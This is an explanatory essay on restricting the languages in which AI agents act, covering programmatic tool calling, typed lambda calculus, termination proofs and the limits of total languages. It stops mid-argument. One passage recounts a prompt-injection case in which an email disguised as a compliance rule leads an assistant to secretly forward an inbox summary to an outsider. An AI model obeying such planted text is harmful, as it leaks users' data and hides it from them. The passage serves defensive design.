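# Typed restrictions on the languages AI agents act in: what they guarantee and what they cost

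## How AI agents act by writing programs, and what it means to restrict the language

An AI agent is a large language model together with software that carries out the model's chosen actions, such as searching a database, editing a file or sending an email. The agent's action language is the programming or plan language in which it expresses what it will do, before anything runs. Many current agents use Python or JavaScript, which can express any computation, including ones that never end. In some smaller languages, every program is certain to stop. The classic example is the simply typed lambda calculus, which Alonzo Church published in 1940. An agent restricted to such a language could never start a program that runs forever, but it also could not write some useful programs.

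The model by itself only turns text into text. *Coding or Cheating* (2026), an investigation of coding agents, calls the non-learned code around the model the "harness" and describes the loop it runs. The harness starts a history containing the task. It sends the model this history and a list of tools, which are functions the harness can run on request, and adds the model's reply to the history. If the reply contains no tool call, the harness returns it as the final answer. Otherwise, the harness runs the requested tools, adds their results to the history and calls the model again.

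### One call at a time, or one program

Under direct tool calling, the model's reply names a function and its arguments, and the harness calls the function and adds the result to the model's context, the text the model reads before its next reply. In Google's *Using Tools with Gemini API*, for example, the model returns a short piece of JSON (a text format for structured data) with the function name `get_order_status` and an order number, and the developer's application makes the call.

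Programmatic tool calling replaces the single call with a program in which the tools appear as ordinary functions. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer it to developers. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* gives a small task that shows the difference: find out which of 20 employees have overspent their budgets. With direct calls the model requests one employee's expenses, reads them, requests the next employee's, and so on through 20 round trips, while thousands of expense lines pile up in the context. With a program, the model writes something like this once:

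```
for person in employees:
    if sum(get_expenses(person)) > get_limit(person):
        print(person)
```

The program runs in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer. It pauses at each tool call until the developer's application supplies the result. The model receives only the printed names, a few lines instead of hundreds of kilobytes.

*Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024) had models act by writing Python and found success rates up to 20 percentage points higher than with text or JSON actions, with up to 30% fewer actions. According to Letta's *Programmatic Tool Calling with Any LLM* (2025), most agents still picked single tools from a fixed list. Anthropic added programmatic tool calling to its developer API in November 2025.

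How much programs help depends on the model and the task. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models 309 function-calling problems to solve both with direct calls and with programs, and 11 of the models did at least as well with programs. GPT-4o, one of the three exceptions, fell from 81.9% to 55.0% because it kept writing the code for a line break instead of an actual line break, so any script longer than one line failed with a syntax error. Programs should help most when a task involves a lot of data. *ProgAgent* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this by enlarging the databases behind its tasks in steps without changing the instructions. The share of tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro solved at least once in eight attempts dropped from 95% to 42% with direct calls but stayed above 90% with programs. The comparison somewhat favors programs, because *ProgAgent*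 kept only tasks that the same model could solve with programs at every database size.

Both developers recommend programs for only some tasks. On a customer-service benchmark where each turn needs only one or two calls, Anthropic found that using programs left scores unchanged and raised cost by about 8%. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* advises direct calls for single lookups, for steps where each result needs fresh judgment from the model, and by default for any action that changes something or needs approval.

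### The lambda calculus and its types

The budget script uses loops, comparisons, lists and printing. Proving things about all programs in a language is easier when the language has almost no features, and the standard choice is the lambda calculus. Its terms come in three forms: a variable such as *x*; a function λ*x*. *M*, which takes an argument under the name *x* and returns *M*; and an application *M N*, which applies *M* to *N*. Computing means repeatedly using one rule, which turns (λ*x*. *M*) *N* into *M* with *N* in place of *x*.

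Take the function that applies another function twice, λf. λx. f (f x), and give it a doubling function and the number 5. (Numbers and `double` are conveniences here; the pure calculus encodes them as functions too.)

```
(λf. λx. f (f x)) double 5
→  (λx. double (double x)) 5
→  double (double 5)
→  double 10
→  20
```

The first step replaces f with `double`, the second replaces x with 5, and the rest is arithmetic. After four steps no rule applies, so the computation ends. Some other terms never finish. The untyped calculus lets a function take itself as its argument, as in x x, and programmers can use this self-application to build every kind of recursion, including recursion that never ends.

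Types are labels that limit which terms a function can be applied to. The online tutorial *Solving the halting problem* starts with base types, such as Int for whole numbers and Bool for true and false, and builds function types from them with an arrow, so that `double` has type Int → Int. Each function declares the type of its argument, and a function of type A → B accepts only an argument of type A and returns a result of type B. With f declared as Int → Int and x as Int, the twice-function has type (Int → Int) → Int → Int. It can be applied to `double`, but applying it to True is a type error, which the type checker, the program that enforces these rules, reports without running the code.

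*Solving the halting problem* uses nearly the same evaluator for the typed calculus as for the untyped one, and it could delete the types after checking. The restriction therefore works only by rejecting programs, such as the term x x. A theorem guarantees that every program that passes the check will stop.

### What no checker can decide

A language is Turing-complete if it can express every computable function. Any such language can therefore also express programs that never stop. The untyped lambda calculus is Turing-complete, and so are Python and JavaScript if we ignore the memory limits of real machines.

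The halting problem is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this in every case. If one existed, a programmer could write a program that uses the algorithm to predict whether the program itself will stop and then does the opposite, which would make the prediction wrong.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, extends this from stopping to behaviour in general. If a property concerns what a program does rather than how its text looks, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program in a Turing-complete language, whether the program has it.

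A two-line agent program shows why this matters for anyone who wants to vet agents' code:

```
mystery()
send_email(outsider, inbox)
```

Suppose `mystery` is some computation that sends no email itself. The program leaks the inbox if and only if `mystery` stops. A checker that could always determine whether a program leaks the inbox could therefore solve the halting problem, so no such checker exists.

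The two theorems rule out only a checker that always gives an answer, handles every program in an unrestricted language, and is never wrong. A checker that gives up one of these requirements is possible, and the usual choice is to let it err in one direction only. It accepts a program when the program's form guarantees good behaviour and rejects everything else, including some harmless programs. The type rules above work like this. In the tutorial's version of the calculus, which adds if-then-else, both branches must have the same type, so the checker rejects "if True then 3 else False" even though it would always return 3.

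Designers who restrict a language deliberately accept losses of this kind. The theorems imply that there will be some, but they don't show how often an agent on a real task would have a use for one of the rejected programs, which has to be measured.

### Safety properties and liveness properties

Computer scientists divide requirements on a running program into two kinds, which Leslie Lamport named in 1977. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, so any violation shows up after finitely many steps. "This program never emails anyone outside the company" is a safety property, because the program violates it the moment it sends such an email. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. No partial run can violate it, because the good thing could still happen later.

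People often list termination among the safety guarantees of a language. Strictly speaking it is a liveness property, and the software newsletter Computer Things classifies it that way too. Consider an agent that is waiting for a signature:

```
while get_status(report) != "approved":
    remind(manager)
```

Even after a thousand reminders, this program has not violated the requirement that it eventually stop, because the manager may still approve the report before the next reminder. By contrast, the requirement that the program stop within 1,000 steps is a safety property, because an observer can see the violation when the program takes step 1,001.

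A harness can enforce a bound by counting steps or timing the run, without analyzing the program. Anthropic's system does this for single tool calls by returning an error to the waiting program if a result has not arrived after about four minutes. Establishing that a program will terminate takes more than monitoring. It requires an argument about the program or the whole language, which someone can make before the program runs. Even then, a program that is certain to stop may take longer than anyone is prepared to wait.

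A program that is guaranteed to stop can still be unsafe in the everyday sense. In prompt injection, the best-known attack on agents, an agent obeys text in the data it reads as if that text were an instruction. In *Guardians of the Agents*, Meijer describes an email assistant with two tools, one for fetching mail and one for sending it. The user asks for a summary of her inbox. One of the messages contains a paragraph, disguised as a compliance rule, that tells the assistant to send the summary to an outside address and not to mention it. The assistant complies. The harmful action is a single function call that finishes at once, so a guarantee of termination would not have prevented it.

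Meijer's remedy also restricts the action language, but for a different purpose. The model must write its whole plan in a fixed format before any email arrives, so that nothing in an email can add a step. A separate program then checks the plan against explicit rules, for example that fetched mail must not flow into a message to an outside address, and the plan runs only if it passes.

### Three meanings of "restricted"

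Engineers who say they have restricted an agent's language most often mean that they have made fewer operations available. *What is Codemode* (Ronacher, 2026) describes how the coding agent Pi runs JavaScript that the model has written. The programs get no network, no file system, no timers and limited memory, and can affect the outside world only by calling tools. OpenAI's runtime is similar. In both cases the language is still JavaScript, and an endless loop that calls no tools is a legal program.

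Taking operations away from agents has drawbacks, and *Is Bash All You Need* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) measured them in one case. Agents worked on 174 office tasks in a simulated software company. Some had an unrestricted command shell, some wrote Python programs that could act only through a catalog of 60 typed tools, and some called the same tools one at a time.

| Average score | Free shell | Programs over the catalog | Single typed calls |
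|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.4% | 52.9% | 44.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.1% | 45.1% | 45.3% |

The shell did much better with both models. Part of the gap may come from the catalog, which the researchers had to build because the benchmark has none. Part may also come from training, since developers train their models heavily on shell commands. The result doesn't measure what agents lose without recursion, because they could write loops in both the shell and the restricted Python.

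A type discipline controls which values may be used where. It can give a language type safety, which means that a well-typed program never reaches an undefined state. A type-safe language may still contain programs that run forever, as Java and Haskell do. *Solving the halting problem* notes that adding unrestricted recursion to the typed lambda calculus leaves the types catching the same errors as before but removes the guarantee that programs halt.

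If every program is to stop, the language must exclude general recursion, the ability of a function to call itself with no guarantee that the calls ever end. It must also exclude unbounded loops like the one that reminds the manager. It could still allow the budget script, whose loop runs once for each name on a finite list, provided that each tool call returns. A language in which every accepted program stops and returns a result on every input is called a total language.

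A designer can impose any of these restrictions without the others. The simply typed lambda calculus has a type discipline and no general recursion, but it doesn't limit which operations programs can perform. If a designer adds a `send_email` function with a suitable type, programs will still reliably finish, but they can send email to anyone. For an agent that has to act in a restricted language, the two questions that matter are what the restriction guarantees about the programs it still allows, and which tasks the agent can no longer do or does less well.

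## How simple types exclude self-application and force every program to stop

The type checker of the simply typed lambda calculus checks a term with three rules, one for each form of term. The rules go back to Church's *A Formulation of the Simple Theory of Types* (1940), which he wrote as a foundation for logic rather than a programming language. The guarantee that typed programs stop is a separate theorem about these rules, and proving it takes more work than stating them.

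### The three typing rules

The type of a term can depend on the types of its variables. For example, the type of f x depends on the type of f. The checker therefore keeps a list of variables and their types, called a context and written Γ. The statement Γ ⊢ M : A means that M has type A if its variables have the types listed in Γ.

```
Variable:     if Γ contains x : A,                then  Γ ⊢ x : A
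Function:     if Γ, x : A ⊢ M : B,                then  Γ ⊢ λx: A. M : A → B
Application:  if Γ ⊢ M : A → B  and  Γ ⊢ N : A,   then  Γ ⊢ M N : B
```

For a variable, the checker looks up its type in the context. For a function, it adds the declared argument x : A to the context and works out the type of the body. For an application, it requires the argument to have exactly the type the function accepts.

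Here is how the rules give the twice-function its type:

```
f : Int → Int, x : Int  ⊢  f x : Int                       (application)
f : Int → Int, x : Int  ⊢  f (f x) : Int                   (application)
f : Int → Int           ⊢  λx: Int. f (f x) : Int → Int    (function)
⊢  λf: Int → Int. λx: Int. f (f x) : (Int → Int) → Int → Int   (function)
```

Each rule builds the type of a term from the types of its parts, so every part of a well-typed term has a type. A variable keeps the same type wherever it occurs in the body of its function. These two facts are enough to exclude self-application.

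Church's version has three conditions for a well-formed formula, which match the rules above one for one. It writes types as subscripts on symbols and has two base types, one for propositions and one for individuals.

### Omega and the Y combinator

In the untyped calculus, the standard example of a program that never stops is Omega, which applies the function λx. x x to itself. The only possible step replaces both occurrences of x in the body with the argument, and the result is the term it started from:

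```
(λx. x x) (λx. x x)
→  (λx. x x) (λx. x x)
→  (λx. x x) (λx. x x)  →  ...
```

Omega does nothing useful, but a small change turns it into a tool for writing recursive functions. Put a function f in front of the self-application, and call the result W:

```
W = λx. f (x x)
W W  →  f (W W)  →  f (f (W W))  →  ...
```

Each step now produces another copy of f. The Y combinator is the function that builds W W for any f it receives:

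```
Y = λf. (λx. f (x x)) (λx. f (x x))
```

Y f turns into W W, which turns into f (W W), so Y f and f (Y f) compute the same thing. That makes Y a fixed-point operator, and it gives the untyped calculus general recursion. To define the factorial function, a programmer writes one round of the computation and leaves a parameter, here called `self`, for the recursive call:

```
f = λself. λn. if n = 0 then 1 else n × self (n − 1)

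Y f 2  →  ...  →  2 × (W W 1)  →  ...  →  2 × (1 × (W W 0))  →  ...  →  2
```

The function f never mentions itself. W W supplies a fresh copy of f each time the computation needs one, and the copying ends when n reaches 0. With a starting value of −1 it would never end. (In languages that evaluate arguments before calling a function, such as Python, W W would keep unfolding before f could run. Programmers there write λv. x x v in place of x x, which delays the next copy until something calls it.)

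Logicians knew the same pattern as Russell's paradox, which concerns the set of all sets that do not contain themselves. In the lambda calculus version, f is the operation `not`, and W W turns into not (W W), so W W is equivalent to its own negation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Church's Type Theory*, distinguishing the types of numbers, sets of numbers, functions and so on lets logicians reason about sets without such paradoxes.

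### Why x x has no simple type

Suppose the checker is looking for a type for x x. By the application rule, the x on the left must have a function type A → B, and the x on the right must have type A. Both are the same variable, so both have the same type:

```
A  =  A → B
```

No simple type satisfies this equation. Types are finite expressions, and A → B contains all the arrows in A plus at least one more, so it is longer than A. Repeatedly substituting A → B for A gives (A → B) → B, then ((A → B) → B) → B, and so on without end.

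Every part of a well-typed term must have a type, so the checker also rejects every term that contains x x, including Omega and Y. It even rejects some terms that stop, such as (λx. x x) (λy. y), which returns λy. y after two steps.

Excluding self-application rules out only one way of writing an endless program. Some other term might run forever without containing x x, and the memory cells described below make that possible. Self-application also does not always lead to endless programs. *Normalization for Typed Lambda Calculi* (Geuvers, 2026) gives λx. x x a type in System F, a larger calculus in which one function can work at many types, and proves that every program in System F stops. A proof of termination therefore has to cover all well-typed terms at once.

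### Why the obvious proof fails

The theorem is that every well-typed term is strongly normalizing, which means that evaluation eventually stops in any order, including orders that take steps inside a function's body before the function is called. In the untyped calculus, the order can determine whether evaluation stops. The function λx. 5 ignores its argument, so applying it to Omega gives 5 immediately if the outer application is evaluated first, but evaluation never stops if the argument has to be fully evaluated first.

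*Strong normalization proofs* (Hindley and Seldin, 2012) calls this the main property that typed systems have and untyped systems lack. Saarland University's *Beta reduction terminates on simply typed terms* credits the first proof to William Tait, who published it in 1967. Luis Sanchis also published a proof that year. Turing had shown around 1941 that every typed term has at least one evaluation that ends, but his argument wasn't published until 1980. *Intensional interpretations of functionals of finite type I* (Tait, 1967) studies System T, Kurt Gödel's extension of the calculus with a limited form of recursion. Tait's method has become the standard one.

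The natural first way to prove that every term stops is induction on terms, but it fails at application, as *Strong Normalization for Simply Typed Lambda Calculus* (Ziliani, 2012) shows. The induction assumes that a term's parts stop and tries to show that the whole term does too. This works for a variable, which cannot take any steps, and for a function λx. M, which can take steps only inside M. In an application M N, M and N each stop on their own, but M may turn into a function λx. P, and the next step then replaces x with N inside P. The resulting term was not part of M N, so the assumption doesn't apply to it.

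Omega shows that no version of this argument could work without using types. Both halves of Omega are the function λx. x x, which has already stopped because it cannot take a step, but applying one half to the other gives a program that runs forever.

Measuring the term's size doesn't help either, because a step can make the term larger. Tolmach points out in *Normalization of STLC* that a step can also duplicate unfinished work. If the twice-function receives an argument that still needs a thousand steps, the next term may contain two copies of that argument.

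### Tait's proof

Tait's idea was to prove something stronger than stopping. Knowing that a function stops when left alone is not enough. The proof also needs to know that it gives well-behaved results when other terms use it. The stronger property is reducibility, and its definition follows the structure of types:

```
M is reducible at a base type  if  M is strongly normalizing.
M is reducible at A → B        if  M N is reducible at B
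                                   for every N that is reducible at A.
```

A term of type Int is reducible if it stops. A term of type Int → Int is reducible if applying it to any Int that stops gives an Int that stops. A term of type (Int → Int) → Int is reducible if applying it to any reducible function from Int to Int gives an Int that stops. The definition is not circular, because reducibility at type A → B depends only on reducibility at A and B, which are shorter types.

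Reducibility is used only in the proof, so no algorithm has to check it. The proof shows that well-typed terms are reducible and that reducible terms stop.

**Reducible terms stop.** At a base type this is true by definition. Now suppose a term M is reducible at A → B. If a variable y is reducible at A, then M y is reducible at B. Since B is a shorter type than A → B, we can assume by induction that terms reducible at B stop, so M y stops. Any endless evaluation of M would also give an endless evaluation of M y, so M stops as well.

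The argument assumed that the variable y is reducible. This holds because a variable has no function body, so applying it to arguments triggers no step. A term such as y N₁ N₂ can take steps only inside N₁ and N₂, and if those stop, the whole term stops. At a base type, this makes the term reducible. At a function type, applying the term to another reducible argument gives a term of the same form at a shorter type. Geuvers therefore proves the two claims together by a single induction on types.

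**Well-typed terms are reducible.** The proof checks each of the three typing rules, using a more general claim: if a term has type A, and reducible terms of the right types replace its variables, then the result is reducible at A. Functions require the more general claim because whether λx. M is reducible depends on how its body M behaves after an argument replaces x.

For a variable, the claim holds at once, because a reducible term has replaced it.

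The first attempt failed on applications M N. Now, by the induction hypothesis, M is reducible at A → B and N is reducible at A, so M N is reducible at B by the definition of reducibility.

A function λx. M of type A → B is reducible if (λx. M) N is reducible at B for every N that is reducible at A. By the induction hypothesis, M[N/x], which is the body M with N in place of x, is reducible at B. It remains to show that (λx. M) N, which reduces to M[N/x] in one step, is also reducible at B.

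If M[N/x] and N both stop, then (λx. M) N stops too. Its evaluation can take steps inside M and inside N, but both stop, so it must eventually apply the function. It then reaches a term that M[N/x] could also have reached, so evaluation from there must end. The same reasoning works when further arguments follow N, which extends it from base types to function types. Without the condition on N, the claim fails for terms like (λx. 5) Omega, which can step to 5 but can also run forever by evaluating Omega. The proof meets the condition because N is reducible, and reducible terms stop.

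The proof finishes by replacing every variable in a well-typed term with itself. This is allowed because variables are reducible, and it leaves the term unchanged. The term is therefore reducible, so it stops under every order of evaluation.

Ahmed (2023) notes in *Logical Relations* that applications were the hard case in the failed proof, whereas here they are easy and functions are hard. The proof does not extend to Omega because it would need reducibility at a type A equal to A → B, the same equation that left x x without a type. Reducibility at A would then be defined in terms of itself, so the proof would have no valid definition to use.

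Ahmed and Tolmach both prove a slightly weaker theorem, for a fixed order that evaluates arguments before the call. That is enough for an ordinary interpreter, which uses only one order. Urciuoli (2023), in *A Formal Proof of the Strong Normalization Theorem for System T*, proves the strong version for both the simply typed calculus and System T in Agda, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Allais, Hameer and colleagues proposed the theorem as a benchmark for comparing such proof-checking systems.

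The theorem concerns the pure calculus, but an agent's language would also have built-in operations such as `get_expenses`. In *Recursion*, Tatlock (2015) assumes that each built-in operation, given values of the right types, produces a value of the right type. A guarantee that agents' programs terminate needs the same assumption about tools.

### Type safety says nothing about stopping

Programmers usually want types for a different reason, to prevent meaningless operations. UT Austin's *Simply Typed Lambda Calculus* gives the example 7 + (λx. x), which adds a function to a number. This term is stuck because no evaluation rule applies to it and it isn't a finished value. Stuck terms are the undefined states that type safety rules out, a guarantee Robin Milner summarized in the slogan "well-typed programs cannot go wrong."

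The usual proof has two parts:

```
Progress:      a well-typed program is either a finished value or can take a step.
Preservation:  if a well-typed program takes a step, the result is well-typed too.
```

Progress holds because the typing rules exclude stuck terms. For example, in a well-typed application M N, either M or N can take a step, or both are finished values. If both are finished values, M must be a function, because it has a function type and only functions are finished values of that type, so the application itself can take a step. Preservation depends mainly on showing that replacing a variable with a term of the same type doesn't change the type of the whole term. Progress and preservation together give type safety, since a well-typed program stays well-typed after every step and so never gets stuck.

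Neither part limits the number of steps, so a program that always has another step to take satisfies both. Even Omega, which has no simple type, meets Ahmed's formal definition of a safe term because it never gets stuck. The proof of type safety covers one step at a time, whereas the proof of termination has to cover whole evaluations. Language designers can therefore add many features to a typed language without losing type safety, though a single one of those features may be enough to lose termination.

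### Three features that bring endless programs back

**A fixed-point operator.** The most direct way to restore recursion is to add it as a built-in operation. Y has no simple type, so Tatlock adds an operator `fix` that does the same job, with the typing rule that if g has type A → A, then fix g has type A. PCF, a small language that researchers often use as a model of typed programming, is essentially the simply typed lambda calculus with numbers and `fix`. Since fix g turns into g (fix g), applying it to the function that returns its argument unchanged gives an endless program of type Int:

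```
fix (λx: Int. x)
→  fix (λx: Int. x)  →  ...
```

Tait's proof fails only at `fix`, which is not reducible because it can take a reducible function and return a term that never stops.

**Unrestricted recursive types.** A recursive type is one whose definition refers to itself. Many are harmless, such as a list of numbers that is either empty or consists of a number followed by another list. The problem comes when a type refers to itself as the argument of a function. In Haskell, a programmer can define a type `Rec a` whose values are functions from `Rec a` to `a`, and then write Omega:

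```
newtype Rec a = Fold { unfold :: Rec a -> a }
omega = (\x -> unfold x x) (Fold (\x -> unfold x x))
```

The first line amounts to the equation A = A → B, with `Fold` and `unfold` converting between the two sides. The second line then passes the type checker, even though it uses no recursive function or loop. Ahmed shows that Omega can have any type in such a language, since it never returns a value that could fail to match its type.

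The Y combinator works the same way. The bug report *Compiler loops indefinitely on Morris-style fixed-point operator*, for the Haskell compiler GHC, defines factorial with a type like `Rec`. The program compiled normally when it only defined the function, but adding a call to compute the factorial of 2 made the compiler itself loop forever.

Tait's proof does not work for recursive types, because unfolding one can produce a longer type, which would leave reducibility without a proper definition. Ahmed proves type safety using a weaker property, that a term behaves according to its type for the next *k* steps. Because any program that gets stuck does so after a finite number of steps, this property is enough to show that a program never gets stuck, but it cannot show that the program ends.

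Proof assistants must exclude such types, because a program in their language that never stops could serve as a proof of anything. Tolmach runs into this restriction while formalizing Tait's argument in the proof assistant Rocq. The most natural definition of reducibility uses reducibility itself on the left of an arrow, just as `Rec` does, so Rocq rejects it. Defining reducibility by recursion on types avoids the problem.

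**Memory cells that hold functions.** Most programming languages let a program store a value and change it later. In the example below, `ref` creates a memory cell, `!r` reads the cell `r`, and `:=` overwrites its contents. `Unit` is a type with a single value, written `()`.

```
let r = ref (λx: Unit. x) in
r := (λx: Unit. (!r) x);  (!r) ()
```

The first line creates a cell containing a harmless function. The second line replaces that function with one that calls whatever is in the cell, then calls the new function. Because the cell now contains the new function, the function calls itself. Programmers call this trick Landin's knot, after the computer scientist Peter Landin. All the types are finite, and the term x x appears nowhere. The cell's type, Ref (Unit → Unit), fixes what kind of function it can hold but not what that function will call. The trick would not work with a cell that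 could hold only numbers, because a program cannot call a number.

The *Typing Mutable References* chapter of *Software Foundations* contains a computer-checked proof that a program of this kind returns to the same state every two steps. It also proves progress and preservation for the language, so the language is type-safe even though some of its programs never stop.

### Most typed languages allow endless programs

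Mainstream typed languages include at least one of these features, and usually all three. In Kavvos, in *Recursion*, guaranteed termination is a property "very unusual for a programming language." Each of the following definitions declares a function or value that should produce a number, passes its language's type checker, and never produces one:

```
Haskell:      loop :: Int;  loop = loop
Scala:        def loop: Int = loop
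TypeScript:   function loop(): number { while (true) {} }
```

Removing loops and functions that call themselves by name would not be enough. TypeScript accepts the equation A = A → B almost as written, and with it Omega:

```
type F = (x: F) => void;
const w: F = x => x(x);   w(w);
```

The type checker accepts both this program and the `while` loop. In practice this program crashes when the computer runs out of space for unfinished calls, but the loop can run until something outside the program stops it.

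Type-checking an agent's TypeScript before running it will catch a call that passes text where a tool expects a number, but not a program that runs forever. Types alone do not guarantee termination, so a designer who wants every program in an agent's action language to stop has to exclude every route to general recursion, including routes that may not look like recursion, such as recursive types and stored functions.

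## What cannot be computed once unbounded recursion is gone

Languages in which every program stops can compute only total functions, which give a result for every input, but they differ widely in which ones they can compute. The pure simply typed lambda calculus can do little more than add and multiply, while stronger languages have short programs that produce enormous results. The table ranks the main languages by the functions on whole numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) that their programs can compute.

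| Language | Functions on whole numbers |
|---|---|
| Simply typed calculus, all numbers at one base type | Combinations of addition, multiplication and a test for zero |
| The same calculus, inputs at larger types | Also 2ⁿ and taller towers of exponentials, but not subtraction |
| System T | All functions provably total in Peano arithmetic |
| System F | All functions provably total in second-order arithmetic |
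| Untyped calculus, Python | All computable functions, along with programs that never stop |

Peano arithmetic is the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, including induction. Second-order arithmetic adds axioms about sets of numbers, and more theorems follow from it.

### Arithmetic with Church numerals

The pure calculus has no built-in numbers, so programmers encode the number n as a function that applies another function n times. The twice-function is the number 2:

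```
0 = λf. λx. x
1 = λf. λx. f x
2 = λf. λx. f (f x)
```

These are the Church numerals. With a single base type o, they all have the type (o → o) → o → o, or Nat for short. A Church numeral is in effect a loop that runs n times, and arithmetic consists of combining such loops. Zakrzewski, in *Definable Functions in the Simply Typed λ-Calculus*, gives the terms:

```
add    = λn. λm. λf. λx. n f (m f x)
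times  = λn. λm. λf. λx. n (m f) x
ifzero = λn. λa. λb. λf. λx. n (λy. b f x) (a f x)
```

The term `add` applies f to x m times and then n more times. The term `times` applies f m times, and does this n times over. The term `ifzero` starts from a and replaces the current value with b in every round of the loop, so the result is a only if there are no rounds.

Helmut Schwichtenberg proved in the 1970s that the terms taking and returning numbers of type Nat compute exactly the extended polynomials, which are the functions built from 0, 1 and the arguments with `add`, `times` and `ifzero`. Richard Statman proved the same result.

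The function that returns 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones is not an extended polynomial. From some point on, an extended polynomial of one argument never decreases, but this function goes up and down forever. The function 2ⁿ is not an extended polynomial either, because it grows faster than every polynomial.

Zakrzewski found that researchers commonly stated the theorem too broadly, believing that it also held when a compound type replaces o throughout. With such a type, a program can compute the remainder of n after division by any fixed k, provided the language also treats λx. M x and M as the same term. The program lines up the k possible answers, uses n to rotate the line n times, and returns the answer at the front. Even then, no program can halve a number or subtract 1 from it if the result must have the same type as the input.

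### Inputs at a larger type

A numeral only applies a function repeatedly, so it also has the type (A → A) → A → A for any other type A. If the input may have one of these larger types while the output stays at Nat, the term λn. n 2 computes 2ⁿ. For n = 3, it applies the numeral 2 three times, which turns f into eight applications of f. Nguyễn (2019) notes in *Typed λ-calculi and superclasses of regular transductions* that further layers of types give a tower of exponentials of any fixed height.

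Subtracting 1 from n also becomes possible. The program starts with the pair (0, 0) and replaces the current pair (a, b) with (b, b + 1) n times. The first number in the last pair is the answer. For n = 3, the pairs are (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 3), so the answer is 2. The input has to repeat an operation on pairs of numbers, so its type is larger than the type of the numbers inside the pairs. The output therefore cannot be used as the next input, and a loop that repeatedly subtracts 1 does not pass the type checker.

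That loop would have computed subtraction, and no other term can compute it either, whatever types it uses. Suppose some term computed m − n, returning 0 whenever the true answer is negative. We could then test its result for zero to decide whether m ≤ n. Now interpret the base type as a set with two elements. There are only finitely many functions between two finite sets, so every type becomes a finite set, including the type of m. But there are infinitely many numerals, so two different ones must stand for the same element. Say they are 7 and 12. The comparison must then give the same answer for 7 ≤ 7 and 12 ≤ 7, although the first is true and the second is false.

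There is a similar limit on yes-or-no questions. According to Nguyễn, a typed term can recognize a set of numbers only if the set eventually repeats with a fixed period, as the even numbers do, so no term can recognize the primes. For text, the recognizable sets are the regular languages, which are those a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognize. The calculus therefore cannot check whether the brackets in a string match, even though it can compute 2 to the power 2ⁿ. In 2019 researchers still had no satisfying description of all the numerical functions it can compute this way.

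*Recursion does not always help* (2022) proves that adding unrestricted recursion to the pure typed calculus yields no new total functions on Church numerals. The losses above therefore come from the encoding rather than the ban on recursion, because a program can use an encoded number only as a loop counter. An agent's language would have built-in numbers, text and comparisons, so we can infer little from these losses about what an agent would lose.

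### Recursion that always counts down

System T, the extension that Gödel published in 1958, has built-in numbers and one operator for recursion:

```
rec a g 0       = a
rec a g (n + 1) = g n (rec a g n)
```

The value at n + 1 may depend on the value at n, so every chain of calls reaches 0. In ordinary programming terms, `rec` is a for-loop with a number of rounds that is settled before the loop begins. Subtracting 1 is now trivial:

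```
pred      = rec 0 (λn. λr. n)
factorial = rec 1 (λn. λr. (n + 1) × r)
```

Suppose first that the loops can produce only numbers. The computable functions are then the primitive recursive ones, which Meyer and Ritchie (1967) studied through a small language of for-loops called Loop. The standard example of a total function outside this class is Ackermann's:

```
A(0, n)         = n + 1
A(m + 1, 0)     = A(m, 1)
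A(m + 1, n + 1) = A(m, A(m + 1, n))
```

Each row of the Ackermann function's table repeatedly applies the function in the row before it. A(1, n) is n + 2, A(2, n) is 2n + 3, and A(3, n) is 2ⁿ⁺³ − 3. A(4, 2) has 19,729 digits. For any primitive recursive function, some row eventually exceeds it.

System T can compute Ackermann's function because `rec` can produce a value of any type, including a function. The program below starts with the row for m = 0 and builds each later row from the previous one, which it calls `prev`:

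```
A = rec (λn. n + 1)
        (λm. λprev. λn. rec 1 (λk. λr. prev r) (n + 1))
```

The inner `rec` applies `prev` n + 1 times, starting from 1. This kind of recursion fails to define Ackermann's function only in languages where functions are not values. Turner (1995) stresses this point in *Elementary Strong Functional Programming* because programmers often cite Ackermann's function as proof that such recursion is weak. By Gödel's result, System T computes every function provably total in Peano arithmetic.

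System F, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1971, gets its strength from polymorphism, the ability of one term to work at many types. A numeral in System F has the type ∀α. (α → α) → α → α, where α can stand for any type. The same numeral can therefore repeat an operation on pairs in one place and on functions in another, which removes the mismatch that blocked subtraction. *The computational content of atomic polymorphism* (Ferreira and Vasconcelos, 2018) shows that if α may stand only for types without arrows, the definable functions are again only the extended polynomials.

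### No total language can evaluate all its own programs

A designer could keep moving to stronger total languages, but each of them lacks at least one function that is total and computable. The proof is a diagonal argument. Take a total language L that works on numbers and can add 1. Give each program a number, for instance by reading its text as one long number. Now suppose that L contains an evaluator, a program `eval` for which eval(n, m) is the result of program n on input m. (If n is not the number of a valid program, let the result be 0.) Then L also contains this program:

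```
d(n) = eval(n, n) + 1
```

Since d is a program of L, it has a number, say k. Running d on its own number gives:

```
d(k) = eval(k, k) + 1      by the definition of d
     = d(k) + 1            because program k is d
```

No number is one larger than itself, so L cannot contain `eval`.

Python avoids the contradiction because d(k) calls eval(k, k), which runs d(k) again, and so on without ever returning. In a total language d(k) must have a value, but no value is possible.

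Python can express the evaluator for L, and the evaluator always returns because every program of L stops. It is therefore a total computable function that L cannot express. Adding it to L as a built-in operation gives a stronger total language, but by the same argument the new language cannot express its own evaluator.

### The typed self-interpreter

Brown and Palsberg (2016), in *Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier*, built a self-interpreter for F-omega, a strongly normalizing calculus that extends System F with functions from types to types. Many researchers had thought the diagonal argument ruled out a self-interpreter for any strongly normalizing calculus.

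Their interpreter works on typed codes instead of numbers. The code of a program of type T has its own type, Exp T, and the interpreter `unquote` turns that code back into a program of type T. They also imposed two conditions to exclude trivial codes. A code must have no evaluation steps left, so a program cannot serve as its own code. Different programs must also have different codes, so a program's fully evaluated form cannot serve as its code either.

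In this setting the diagonal program would be λx. λy. (unquote x) x, where the extra λy plays the part of "+ 1". To apply `unquote x` to an argument, x has to be the code of some function, with a type such as Exp (A → B). But x is also the argument of that function, so its type has to be A:

```
A  =  Exp (A → B)
```

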